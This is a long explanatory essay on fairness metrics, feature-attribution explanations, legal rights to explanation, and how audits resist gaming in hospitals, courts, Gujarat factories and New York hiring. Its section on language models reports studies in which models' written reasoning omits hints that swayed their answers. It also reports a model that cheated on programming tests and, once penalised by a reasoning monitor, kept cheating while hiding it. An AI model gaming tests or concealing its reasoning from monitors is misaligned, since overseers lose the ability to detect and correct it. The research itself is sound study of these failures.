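Yang and colleagues also compared rules for choosing a model when the developer has data from only one hospital. Models that encoded the least information about patients' race, sex and age had smaller fairness gaps on outside data than models chosen for having the smallest gap at the original hospital, on average across 42 combinations of outside data, task and grouping. This may be partly because the smallest gap among many models is partly due to chance, like the scores of the top 1 per cent of hospitals in the ministry's ranking,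 and so does not fully carry over to new patients.

Newer, more general models still perform unequally across demographic groups. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, published in 2025, compared radiologists with a leading model that can look for many diseases without separate training for each. The model had consistently larger gaps between groups than the radiologists did, and it missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients, including Black women as a subgroup. Nobody had constrained the model to satisfy a fairness metric, so its gaps are a reason to keep measuring fairness, whether or not such constraints are a good idea.

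### Levelling up instead

Defenders of fairness methods can reply that levelling down is a fault of particular metrics, not of the attempt to make models fairer. Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell make a version of this case in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023). If developers define fairness only as equality between groups, making a model perform worse for the better-served group counts as success. The three call this position "strict egalitarianism by default" because developers adopt it without arguing for it. They find that the field does not do the measurement or analysis needed to justify levelling down, and propose judging models by the harm they do to each group.

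One way to put this into practice is to set a minimum rate. Suppose a regulator required the invented detector to catch at least 85 per cent of ill patients in every group. Group A already passes, so the hospital would leave its results alone. But group B has only the weaker detector. With only yes-or-no results to work from, the hospital could reach 85 per cent only by flagging half of B's unflagged patients at random, which would catch 15 more ill people and add 315 false alarms. If a missed case is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, this would leave group B worse off.

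With a graded score, the hospital could make a better exchange by flagging the patients just below the threshold. The regulator could also limit false alarms, which would rule out random flagging. If the detector could not meet both limits, the hospital would have to improve it or stop using it for group B. A minimum rate therefore puts pressure on the developer that equalised odds does not, but it may leave group B without a detector.

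Developers can also train a model to perform as well as possible for its worst-served group. Zhang and colleagues prefer this aim to equality, partly because developers can always equalise performance later by making the model worse for the other groups. Yet none of the specialised methods they tested for helping the worst-served group beat simple balancing, which means training the model on equal numbers of X-rays from each group. A more sophisticated training objective seems to achieve little if the data contain too little information about a group.

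Better data are therefore the most promising remedy. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) proposes collecting extra information about people whose predictions are uncertain, and reports that this outperforms Hardt's coin flips. In the invented example, the hospital might give some of group B's patients a second test. Collecting more data costs money, which is presumably why developers are drawn to methods that need only the data they already have.

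Other researchers generate the missing examples. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) added synthetic medical images of under-represented conditions and groups to the training data, and found that this made models fairer on patients unlike those they were trained on. *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance* (2026) reports gains in both fairness and accuracy. These results are good evidence that fairness and accuracy need not conflict. However, a generative model can only vary what it has learned from real X-rays, so it is unlikely to produce a sign of disease that nobody has recorded in an under-represented group.

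### Language models that treat everyone alike

Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, usually test fairness with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. Most of these benchmarks reward equal treatment. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 of them and found that a model could get a perfect score on 32 by ignoring group differences altogether.

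Ignoring differences between groups is often right, for example when a bank decides on a loan, but it can also produce mistakes. Wang and colleagues report that Claude, Anthropic's model, answered that American military fitness requirements were the same for men and women. They wrote eight sets of 2,000 questions to test for this kind of error. The right answer treats two groups differently in half of each set and the same in the other half. One question asks whether a shop that bans headwear could refuse to let a job applicant wear a baseball cap, a hijab or neither. The right answer is the cap, because American employers must make reasonable allowance for religious practice.

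The researchers used two scores. *Difference awareness* is the share of questions the model gets right among those that call for treating groups differently. *Contextual awareness* falls when the model distinguishes between groups it should treat alike. Suppose a model correctly distinguishes the groups in 600 of the 1,000 questions that call for it, and wrongly does so in 200 of 1,000 that do not. Its difference awareness is 0.6, and its contextual awareness is 600 ÷ (600 + 200), or 0.75. Guessing would score about a third on each.

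Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Google's Gemma-2 9b and OpenAI's GPT-4o did best on established bias benchmarks, scoring between 0.95 and 1, but seldom scored above 0.75 on the new questions. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness.

A further experiment provides the most direct evidence that pressure for fairness does damage. The researchers added instructions that others had designed to reduce bias, such as telling the model not to take protected characteristics into account. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case. Some models that had correctly answered that women were over-represented in an occupation now answered that neither sex was. Instructions that encouraged models to notice differences made them distinguish between groups that they should have treated alike.

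This does not prove that developers caused the problem by training models to do well on the old benchmarks, because the study did not examine how the models were trained. Some of the "right" answers are also open to dispute, since four of the eight sets depend on value judgements, such as which groups deserve extra effort in recruitment. Wang and colleagues advise users to choose the sets whose values they accept. The answers to the factual questions are harder to dispute. The study did not cover medical reasons for treating groups differently, which would matter most to a hospital.

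*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (October 2026) suggests a more hopeful explanation, that models can often recognise the relevant difference but fall back on the simpler rule of equal treatment when they have to identify it and decide what follows from it in one step. The researchers instead asked models to work out which group differences matter before deciding. Across four benchmarks and ten models, some with trillions of parameters, this did significantly better than asking for a decision straight away. It also beat a one-step method strengthened by simulating a leak of the test questions.

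The improvement fits the explanation but does not establish it, because working in stages helps language models with many kinds of problem. It suggests that developers can recover much of the lost ability without retraining. But people do not usually divide their questions to a chatbot into stages, so developers would have to build the stages into their products.

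## Explanations of medical and legal predictions as a requirement and a score

Fairness metrics compare groups, but a person who receives a high risk score or a worrying diagnosis usually wants to know why the model gave that result, and laws increasingly require an explanation. Developers have built methods that generate explanations automatically, and researchers have devised scores to rank those methods. Explanations can therefore become targets when developers try to meet a legal requirement or maximise a score.

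People want explanations for different purposes. A judge or a hospital may need to justify a decision to an appeal court or the public. A defendant or a patient may want to challenge it and need to know what to dispute. A doctor may want to improve a decision by learning when to ignore the model. An explanation can serve one of these purposes but not another: a list of recorded arrests lets a defendant correct a clerical error, but does not help a judge decide how much weight the score deserves.

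### What the law requires

Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, and the judge ruled out probation partly because COMPAS rated him high-risk. Northpointe treated COMPAS's weights as a trade secret, so Loomis argued that he could not check whether the court had sentenced him on accurate information.

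The Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled against Eric Loomis in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that he could check the 21 questions and answers listed in his COMPAS report and argue that other facts showed the score to be wrong. This protects a defendant against errors in the inputs, but it does not help one whose answers are all correct and who suspects that COMPAS gives too much weight to one of them.

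The court required reports that contain a COMPAS score to include a warning to judges that the weights are secret, that the score describes groups rather than individuals, and that some studies have questioned its racial fairness. Judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

A judge can meet this last condition without using the score any differently. Whatever part the score played, the judge can nearly always cite the seriousness of the crime and the defendant's record as reasons. Loomis's judge said the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS, which may be true, but nobody can verify it. The rule ensures that a sentence has an adequate justification, but not that the stated reasons produced it.

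The judges who made the rule did not know how COMPAS worked either. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked, but "few answers were available". The two sides disagreed about how the score took account of sex. Northpointe had offered to file a brief, but the court refused the offer.

European law requires more. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check had rated her a poor risk. The firm that ran the check told her that it had given certain facts about her equal weight, and the information it supplied suggested that her credit was very good. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people in her position have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually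 applied" to their data.

The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must be faithful. It must also be concise and easy to understand, and the court ruled that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. A company can meet both requirements for a simple scorecard, but a short explanation of a model with millions of parameters has to leave out most of what the model does. An official can judge whether such an explanation is clear much more easily than whether it is true. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed if their data had been different.

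It also handled secrecy differently than the Wisconsin court did. A company that claims a trade secret must show the material to a regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria's general rule that trade secrets override the right of access was therefore unlawful.

The data protection law behind this ruling covers decisions made solely by automated means, but in hospitals and courts a doctor or judge usually makes the final decision. Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* applies when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, it applies even if a human is involved. The person affected can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

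The right in Article 86 seems to have started on 2 August 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Act became generally applicable on that date, and the delay to the high-risk rules covers only three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the delay does not cover it. However, the delayed sections include the rules on which systems count as high-risk, and for the systems that Article 86 covers, they do not apply until 2 December 2027. An organisation could argue that nobody can rely on the right before then.

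Article 86 also helps defendants more than patients. Its right to an explanation covers a list of uses that includes law enforcement, the courts and access to essential services. Most diagnostic software is high-risk because it is a medical device, not because its use is on the list, so a patient whose scan it misreads usually cannot rely on this right.

### A removal test by hand

None of these laws specifies how to measure whether an explanation is good. Researchers have proposed measures, mostly for *feature attributions*, which give each input a number for how much it raised or lowered a prediction. The usual test of faithfulness is to remove the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and see how much the prediction changes.

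A hypothetical model predicts a patient's risk of readmission by adding half a point for each year of age, six points for each hospital admission in the past year and one point for each regular medicine. A patient aged 80 with four admissions and five medicines scores 40 + 24 + 5 = 69, which means a predicted risk of 69 per cent. Explanation A ranks age first, then admissions, then medicines. Explanation B ranks admissions ahead of age.

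The tester removes the inputs one at a time, in the order that each explanation gives, and averages the resulting predictions. A lower average is better, because a faithful explanation should begin with the inputs whose removal lowers the prediction most. But the model cannot run with a blank, so the tester has to replace each removed value with another, such as zero or the value for a typical patient, here someone aged 70 with one admission and four medicines.

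| | One input removed | Two removed | Three removed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation A, zeros | 29 | 5 | 0 | 11.3 |
| Explanation B, zeros | 45 | 5 | 0 | 16.7 |
| Explanation A, typical values | 64 | 46 | 45 | 51.7 |
| Explanation B, typical values | 51 | 46 | 45 | 47.3 |

Explanation A scores better with zeros and Explanation B scores better with typical values, although the model is completely known and nobody has made a mistake. The results differ because typical values show why this patient is at more risk than most, while zeros show what makes up the total. Using zeros also requires a prediction for a newborn baby with four previous admissions. A complex model trained without any such patients may give erratic predictions, and the test would then measure that erratic behaviour rather than the quality of the explanation.

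Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, showed that this happens with real models. They compared LRP, Saliency and KernelSHAP, three well-known attribution methods for images. On handwritten digits, Saliency came first when they replaced the removed pixels with random noise, scoring 20.2 against 25.2 for LRP (lower is better). When they blurred the pixels instead, LRP came first, scoring 19.3 against 23.0 for Saliency. Both replacements are common in published research.

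They then searched 18 combinations of ordinary settings for the one that most favoured each method. On 500 chest X-rays from a pneumonia collection, they could make any of the three methods come first. LRP came first under the standard settings but clearly last under two others. Saliency narrowly won under one of these and KernelSHAP under the other. On ordinary photographs, Saliency stayed ahead in every comparison they reported, so the settings do not always decide the result.

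Even an honest researcher will tend to favour their own method if they try several reasonable settings and publish the one that gives the clearest result. This resembles the regressional variant of Goodhart's Law, except that the researcher is choosing among settings rather than hospitals.

Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking each explanation method under every acceptable setting and averaging the ranks, so that nobody can pick one favourable setting. On a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), LRP averaged 0.29 across all the image collections, KernelSHAP 0.31 and Saliency 0.41, but the ranks varied so much between settings that LRP and KernelSHAP are practically tied. Someone still has to decide which settings are acceptable, and there is no correct answer to check that decision against.

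### Stability and user ratings

Another common score is *stability*. If two patients are almost identical and get almost the same prediction, their explanations should be similar. An unstable explanation does little to help someone plan an appeal, because a trivial correction to the file could change the list of reasons.

However, a method that gave everybody the same explanation would be perfectly stable. Some models' predictions also change abruptly, for example when the predicted risk jumps at a patient's 65th birthday. A faithful explanation should change there too, so a developer who trains for stability may have to give up some faithfulness.

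Researchers also ask people to rate explanations for clarity or for how much they increase trust. These ratings are useful if the aim is to communicate, but people can rate only what they see, which may have little to do with the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned parameters of image models with random ones, erasing what the models had learned. Some popular explanation methods still produced nearly the same pictures, with the edges of the object neatly highlighted, and users would probably have rated those pictures highly.

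### When explanations disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They cared about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each one raised or lowered the prediction.

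The researchers then measured disagreement between six methods. One of their tests used a neural network trained on seven facts about defendants to reproduce COMPAS's division into high and low risk. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of these facts were negatively correlated for some defendants, so facts near the top of one ranking tended to be near the bottom of the other. The methods agreed better on which five facts mattered most, but that is a weak test, because any two sets of five chosen from seven share at least three.

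The methods disagreed more on a model that classified news articles, where each word is an input. For most pairs of methods, fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words appeared in the same position in both lists. For images, two methods that divide a picture into large patches agreed closely (rank correlation 0.90), but two that score individual pixels showed almost no correlation (0.001).

The readmission model shows that explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. A gradient-based method measures how much the prediction would change if an input rose by one unit. It ranks admissions first, medicines second and age last, since a year of age adds only half a point. Multiplying each gradient by the patient's own value puts age first, with 40 points. SHAP divides the difference between this prediction and the average one among the inputs, and it ranks admissions first and age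 second if the average patient is the typical one described above. All three rankings are correct, but each measures something different, and a defendant given a ranking like these is unlikely to be told what it measures.

Practitioners do not seem to have a good way of choosing between conflicting explanations. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists and researchers pairs of them and asked which they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP in two-thirds of the disagreements that involved it. In 86 per cent of responses about how they settled such conflicts, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. An organisation that has to supply an explanation could therefore pick the one that suits it, and an outsider would struggle to show that the choice was wrong.

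One response is to train the model so that the explanation methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) gives developers a way to control the amount of disagreement during training. This may produce a simpler model that is easier to describe, which would be a gain. But agreement is useful evidence mainly when nobody aimed for it, just as two witnesses are more convincing if they have not spoken to each other. After such training, two methods may agree because the developer rewarded agreement, even if both leave out something important.

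### What an attribution cannot tell a patient

Some limits remain however carefully people choose and test an explanation method. SHAP and several other methods are *complete*, meaning their numbers must add up to the difference between the prediction for a person and a reference value, such as the average prediction.

Suppose two models predict the risk of a stroke from blood pressure alone. Both have an average prediction of 20 per cent, and both give 30 per cent to a patient with a reading of 150. A complete method must assign blood pressure +10 percentage points in both cases. Yet a reading of 145 would lower the predicted risk in the first model, where risk rises steadily with blood pressure, and raise it in the second, where risk peaks at 140 and then declines. Because the explanation is the same for both, the patient cannot tell from it which model made the prediction.

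*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves a general version of this for methods that are complete and *linear* (the attribution for the sum of two models is the sum of their attributions). If the models are flexible enough, any attribution is compatible with any model behaviour on inputs close to the patient's. Someone who has only the attribution can do no better than guess whether a small change would raise or lower the prediction.

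The theorem does not apply to very simple models, such as one that only adds up points. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports that standard attributions fail even on simple functions if the inputs are correlated, and suggests giving scores to groups of inputs instead. Attributions can still show that a model relied on something it should have ignored, but they are a poor basis for advice on what to change.

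Anyone with access to the model can easily get round this problem by changing the input and running the model again. The Court of Justice of the European Union suggested something similar when it proposed telling people how different data would have changed the result. Such an answer is guaranteed to be correct for the change that someone tested. However, the organisation can still choose which changes to mention, and most people would rather hear that an unpaid bill affected the result than that their age did.

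Finally, Krishna and colleagues cite earlier research showing that an explanation can look acceptable while the decision rule behind it stays unfair.

### Trials with clinicians

If explanations improve decisions, doctors should do better with them, particularly when the model is wrong. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a randomised study of 457 clinicians at hospitals in 13 American states. Each clinician read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. According to McKnight's Senior Living, there were nine cases, two of them shown without an AI prediction to establish a baseline.

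Some predictions came from a standard model and others from a deliberately biased one, for example one biased towards diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw an explanation, a heat map marking the areas of the chest X-ray that the model had used. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time.

| Change in accuracy from baseline | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
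|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered 2.3 points of the loss from the biased model, but this could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a moderate benefit remains possible, but even a gain of 7.2 points would not have made up for the loss from the biased model.

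The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes explanations that highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in older patients. The heat maps showed evidence of the AI's bias, but the clinicians did not use it. The explanations would have earned credit on a faithfulness score for revealing the bias, although they did little to improve the diagnoses. The study used written cases rather than real patients, and clinicians with more time or training might do better.

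In *Care to Explain?* (2024), Drew Prinster and colleagues gave 220 physicians AI advice on chest X-rays, with either a box marking the relevant area or a comparison with typical images. When the advice was right, physicians who saw the box were correct 92.8 per cent of the time, against 85.3 per cent for those who saw the comparison. When the advice was wrong, those figures fell to 23.6 and 26.1 per cent. The box seems to have made physicians more willing to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

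Tirtha Chanda and colleagues reported in 2024 that explanations raised dermatologists' confidence and their trust in an AI system for diagnosing melanoma, but did not make their diagnoses significantly more accurate than when they saw only the system's predictions. A 2025 study measured how far surgeons and physicians moved towards a model's recommendation when deciding how much blood to order for an operation. On average they moved half the way when they saw only the recommendation, 61 per cent with a SHAP chart added, and 73 per cent when the chart came with a written clinical explanation. They also rated that last version highest for trust and satisfaction.

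A developer who used such ratings as a target would choose the written explanation, which may be the best choice if the model is nearly always right. But it helps for doctors to accept advice more often only when the advice is good, and trials that measure acceptance alone cannot show whether doctors have become better at spotting bad advice.

### Validated black boxes or simpler models

*The false hope of current approaches to explainability in artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) concludes that post-hoc explanations cannot assure anyone that a particular prediction is right, and that hospitals should rely on thorough testing of the model on many kinds of patient. A heat map, for example, shows which parts of an X-ray most influenced a model's prediction, but not what in those parts mattered. If the bright area covers part of a lung, the model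 may have detected fluid, or it may have responded to the shape of a rib or some quirk of the image. Doctors tend to assume that the model used the same feature they would have used.

Medicine already accepts some treatments without an explanation of how they work. The philosopher Alex John London pointed out in 2019 that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anybody knew how it worked, because they could see that it was effective. On this view, requiring a well-tested model to be explainable holds it to a higher standard than a drug, and patients may suffer if the explainable alternative is less accurate.

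But a model can pass its tests at one hospital and fail at the next, and explanations have helped developers find out why. In 2021, Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee used them to show that models for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays relied partly on features such as text markers at the edge of the image, which varied with the source of the data. Ghassemi and colleagues accept this use. It is consistent with Jabbour's results, because a developer can study hundreds of heat maps over several weeks and then check a suspicion by experiment, while a doctor has only a few minutes to assess one patient.

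Others object that patients are owed more than accuracy. Julia Amann and colleagues argued in 2020 that leaving explanations out of medical AI threatens patients' ability to make informed choices about their care. This is a fair point about justifying decisions, but it supports post-hoc explanations only if they are faithful, because patients cannot make an informed choice based on a plausible but false account.

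Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wants to avoid the problem by using models that people can read in the first place. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* (2019), Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model, and nobody would need the original.

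Rudin's example is a rule for predicting rearrest in the Broward County data. It predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three, and no arrest for everybody else. Its accuracy is similar to that of COMPAS. Unlike Loomis, a defendant assessed with this rule could check the result in seconds, and could also see that the rule counts youth and sex against people and object to that.

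A few written rules can predict well from a table of ages and convictions, but not from an X-ray. Rudin's group has designed image models that compare parts of a new picture with stored examples, though a user may still have to guess how two parts are alike. Readable models also do not guarantee better decisions. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model, and found that those who could see how it worked were less able to notice and correct its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

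That experiment weakens the claim that readable models help their users, but the case for requiring them in court mostly holds. A defendant needs to be able to dispute the rule, and a lawyer with days to prepare is better placed to examine it than someone making a quick estimate. Since simple rules seem to predict rearrest about as well as secret ones, a court loses little accuracy by insisting on them. In medical imaging, simple models have more trouble matching the accuracy of complex ones, so for diagnosis it makes more sense to require testing first and treat explanations as an aid to the testers. Even a readable rule may be unfair, since Rudin's, for example, predicts arrests rather than crimes.

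### The reasons that language models write

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary prose, which comes closer to what the European court asked for than a chart of numbers. Many also write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Both kinds of text can be convincing even when the reasons they give had little to do with how the model reached its answer.

The standard test is to plant an influence and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39 per cent of the time.

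In *Walk the Talk?* (2025), Katie Matton and colleagues applied a kind of removal test to models' written explanations of their answers to medical questions. They changed one element of a question at a time, such as a symptom or a fact about the patient, and compared how much that element affected the answer with how often the model's explanation cited it. Some explanations were misleading about which evidence had affected the answer. In a separate set of questions about social bias, the models' explanations hid the influence of people's race or sex. A hospital could run this test without access to the model's internals.

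Planted hints may exaggerate the problem. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) used ordinary questions instead. They asked models whether one thing was larger or earlier than another, then asked the reverse. A model that answers yes to both, with a fluent argument each time, cannot be giving its real reasons both times. They found systematic contradictions like this in 13 per cent of question pairs for GPT-4o mini, but in only 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. The test detects only contradictions, so a model that was consistently influenced by a patient's race would pass it.

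Written reasoning can also be informative without being complete. If a task is too hard for a model to do in one step, the model has to work out the answer in the text, so important steps are likely to appear there. *Monitoring Monitorability* (OpenAI, 2025) found that longer reasoning generally made misbehaviour easier for an observer to detect. However, most medical and legal judgements that worry people do not depend on written steps in this way, since a model can be swayed by a defendant's name without any long calculation.

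Another OpenAI experiment provides the clearest example of Goodhart's Law. Bowen Baker and colleagues (2025) trained a model on programming tasks where it could cheat by making the tests pass without solving the problem. At first, its written reasoning often included plans to cheat, so a second model that read the reasoning could detect them. The researchers then penalised the first model whenever the second flagged its reasoning. With enough of this training, the first model still cheated, but its reasoning no longer mentioned it.

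The models in these experiments are now at least a year old, and newer models may behave differently. The lesson about training is less likely to become outdated, because it depends on the incentive. A developer who rewards a medical model for giving reasons that doctors approve of will get more of those reasons, but may also lose the signs that would tell a doctor when the model is relying on something else.

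## What protects a measure: audits, several measures, secrecy and weaker incentives

An AI developer can keep a model's written reasoning informative by reading it without rewarding or penalising it. Governments seldom have that option with hospitals and police forces, because they measure performance in order to act on it. They can instead have independent auditors check the figures, keep the method of calculation secret, use several measures, change the measures from time to time, or attach smaller rewards to them. The evidence is strongest for independent checks, and most of it comes from a study of factory pollution in western India.

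### Auditors whom the factory does not pay

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to take readings three times a year for the state's pollution regulator. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the work at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably did not take all the readings.

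Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. Their two-year experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. For a random half of the plants, they made four changes:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
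3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how well the two sets of readings matched. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Repeat readings at the other plants showed that auditors under the old system had falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit. They reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59 per cent, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). Many of the false readings were just below the limit, much as English emergency departments recorded many departures just before four hours.

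The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution where the plant was not paying them, so better auditors do not explain the drop.

The plants also reduced their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The official figures would have hidden this reduction, because audit reports showed more pollution once auditors stopped understating it. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which were the most likely to face severe penalties if auditors reported accurately. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70 per cent of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

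The size of the reduction is less certain than the improvement in honesty. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group affect the average, and capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The experiment could not separate the effects of the four changes. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. But Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Without checks, auditors could take the higher pay and report as before, and without random assignment, auditors known for leniency would still win customers. They tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, and warn that the checkers might eventually collude with the auditors.

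The accuracy bonus was itself a target, but it seems to have worked because the second reading came from people who had nothing to gain from any particular result.

Gujarat later changed its audit scheme in response to the study. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require random assignment of auditors but leave fees to later guidelines. The rules also list audits commissioned by companies among an auditor's tasks, so it is unclear how far the random assignment extends. If companies continue to pay their auditors directly, the rules will have adopted only part of what the experiment tested.

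Hospitals and police forces could adopt the same design, but their records are harder to check. Unlike a chimney, which an engineer can measure again the following week, a patient's departure can be timed only once. The checker needs other evidence of the same event, such as a ward's own admission log or a telephone call to the patient. English police inspectors checked police records against recorded calls from the public.

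### Audits that employers can avoid

Around 30 per cent of the plants in Gujarat submitted no audit in a given year, usually claiming that the requirement did not apply to them. The dirtiest plants seem to have been especially likely not to submit one. The researchers could still measure pollution at these plants because they had a list of them. New York City has no equivalent list for its law on hiring software.

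Since July 2023 New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools to choose job applicants to commission a yearly independent audit and publish it. The audit compares selection rates by race and sex, usually with the *impact ratio*, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. In the hospital example used to define demographic parity, the model selected 50 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B, so group B's ratio would be 0.4. American employers generally treat a ratio below 0.8, or four-fifths, as a warning of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can comply even if the ratio it publishes is very low.

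In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits of hiring software. They found 18 audits and only 13 notices telling applicants about the software.

These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different obligations, depending on how each describes its own hiring process. If no audit can be found, the employer may not use such software, may have decided that the law does not apply, or may be hiding an audit. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance".

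Discretion over who is covered also makes the published audits unrepresentative. Suppose 100 employers use hiring software, and 60 of them have impact ratios above 0.8. If a third of those 60 publish audits and none of the other 40 do, the public will see 20 accurate audits, all with ratios above 0.8, even though 40 of the employers use tools that fail the test. In the real sample, nearly all the audits reported ratios above 0.8. Some vendors may have improved their software before the audit, but readers cannot distinguish this from selective publication using the published results.

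Employers have good reasons not to publish audits. A published audit could help someone sue them for discrimination, which may cost far more than the fine for publishing nothing. *Null Compliance* puts that fine at a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. Wright and colleagues cite Donald Campbell's phrase "trapped administrators" for officials who block research because its results could hurt them.

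*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 116 audits in the whole city by November 2024. The audits were very hard to locate, and the city keeps no central register of them.

The state comptroller then reviewed the first two years of enforcement and judged it "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. City officials had examined 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a post on a technology vendor's blog. The city relied largely on complaints and received two in two years. Applicants are unlikely to complain about software they do not know exists. The comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says that officials had particular trouble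 spotting violations when employers did not disclose that they used AI.

The city accepted most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees. But a state audit described in Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) criticises the city for still relying on agencies to report their own AI tools.

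A better law would not let employers decide whether it covers them. For example, the city could require every large employer to file either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no scoring software. Filing neither would then be a violation that an official could detect without knowing anything about the software.

### Hiding the rule

An audit can catch false records, but not accurate ones that people produced just to look good. The obvious defence is to keep the scoring rule secret, because people cannot easily manipulate a score if they do not know what raises it.

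Computer security specialists have argued for decades about relying on secrecy. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs had already written in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns how it works. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, accept that hiding a design can make an attack harder. But they consider secrecy a poor main defence, because it leaves the design's flaws in place and prevents people who might have found and reported them from doing so.

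The comparison with scoring rules is imperfect because programmers can often fix a reported software flaw, whereas a rule based on proxies may stay open to gaming however many people inspect it. A more useful comparison is Kerckhoffs's distinction between a cipher's method, which the enemy may know, and its key, which must stay secret. In Gujarat, auditors knew that 20 per cent of their readings would be repeated, but not which ones. A health ministry could similarly publish its formula and keep secret which records it will check.

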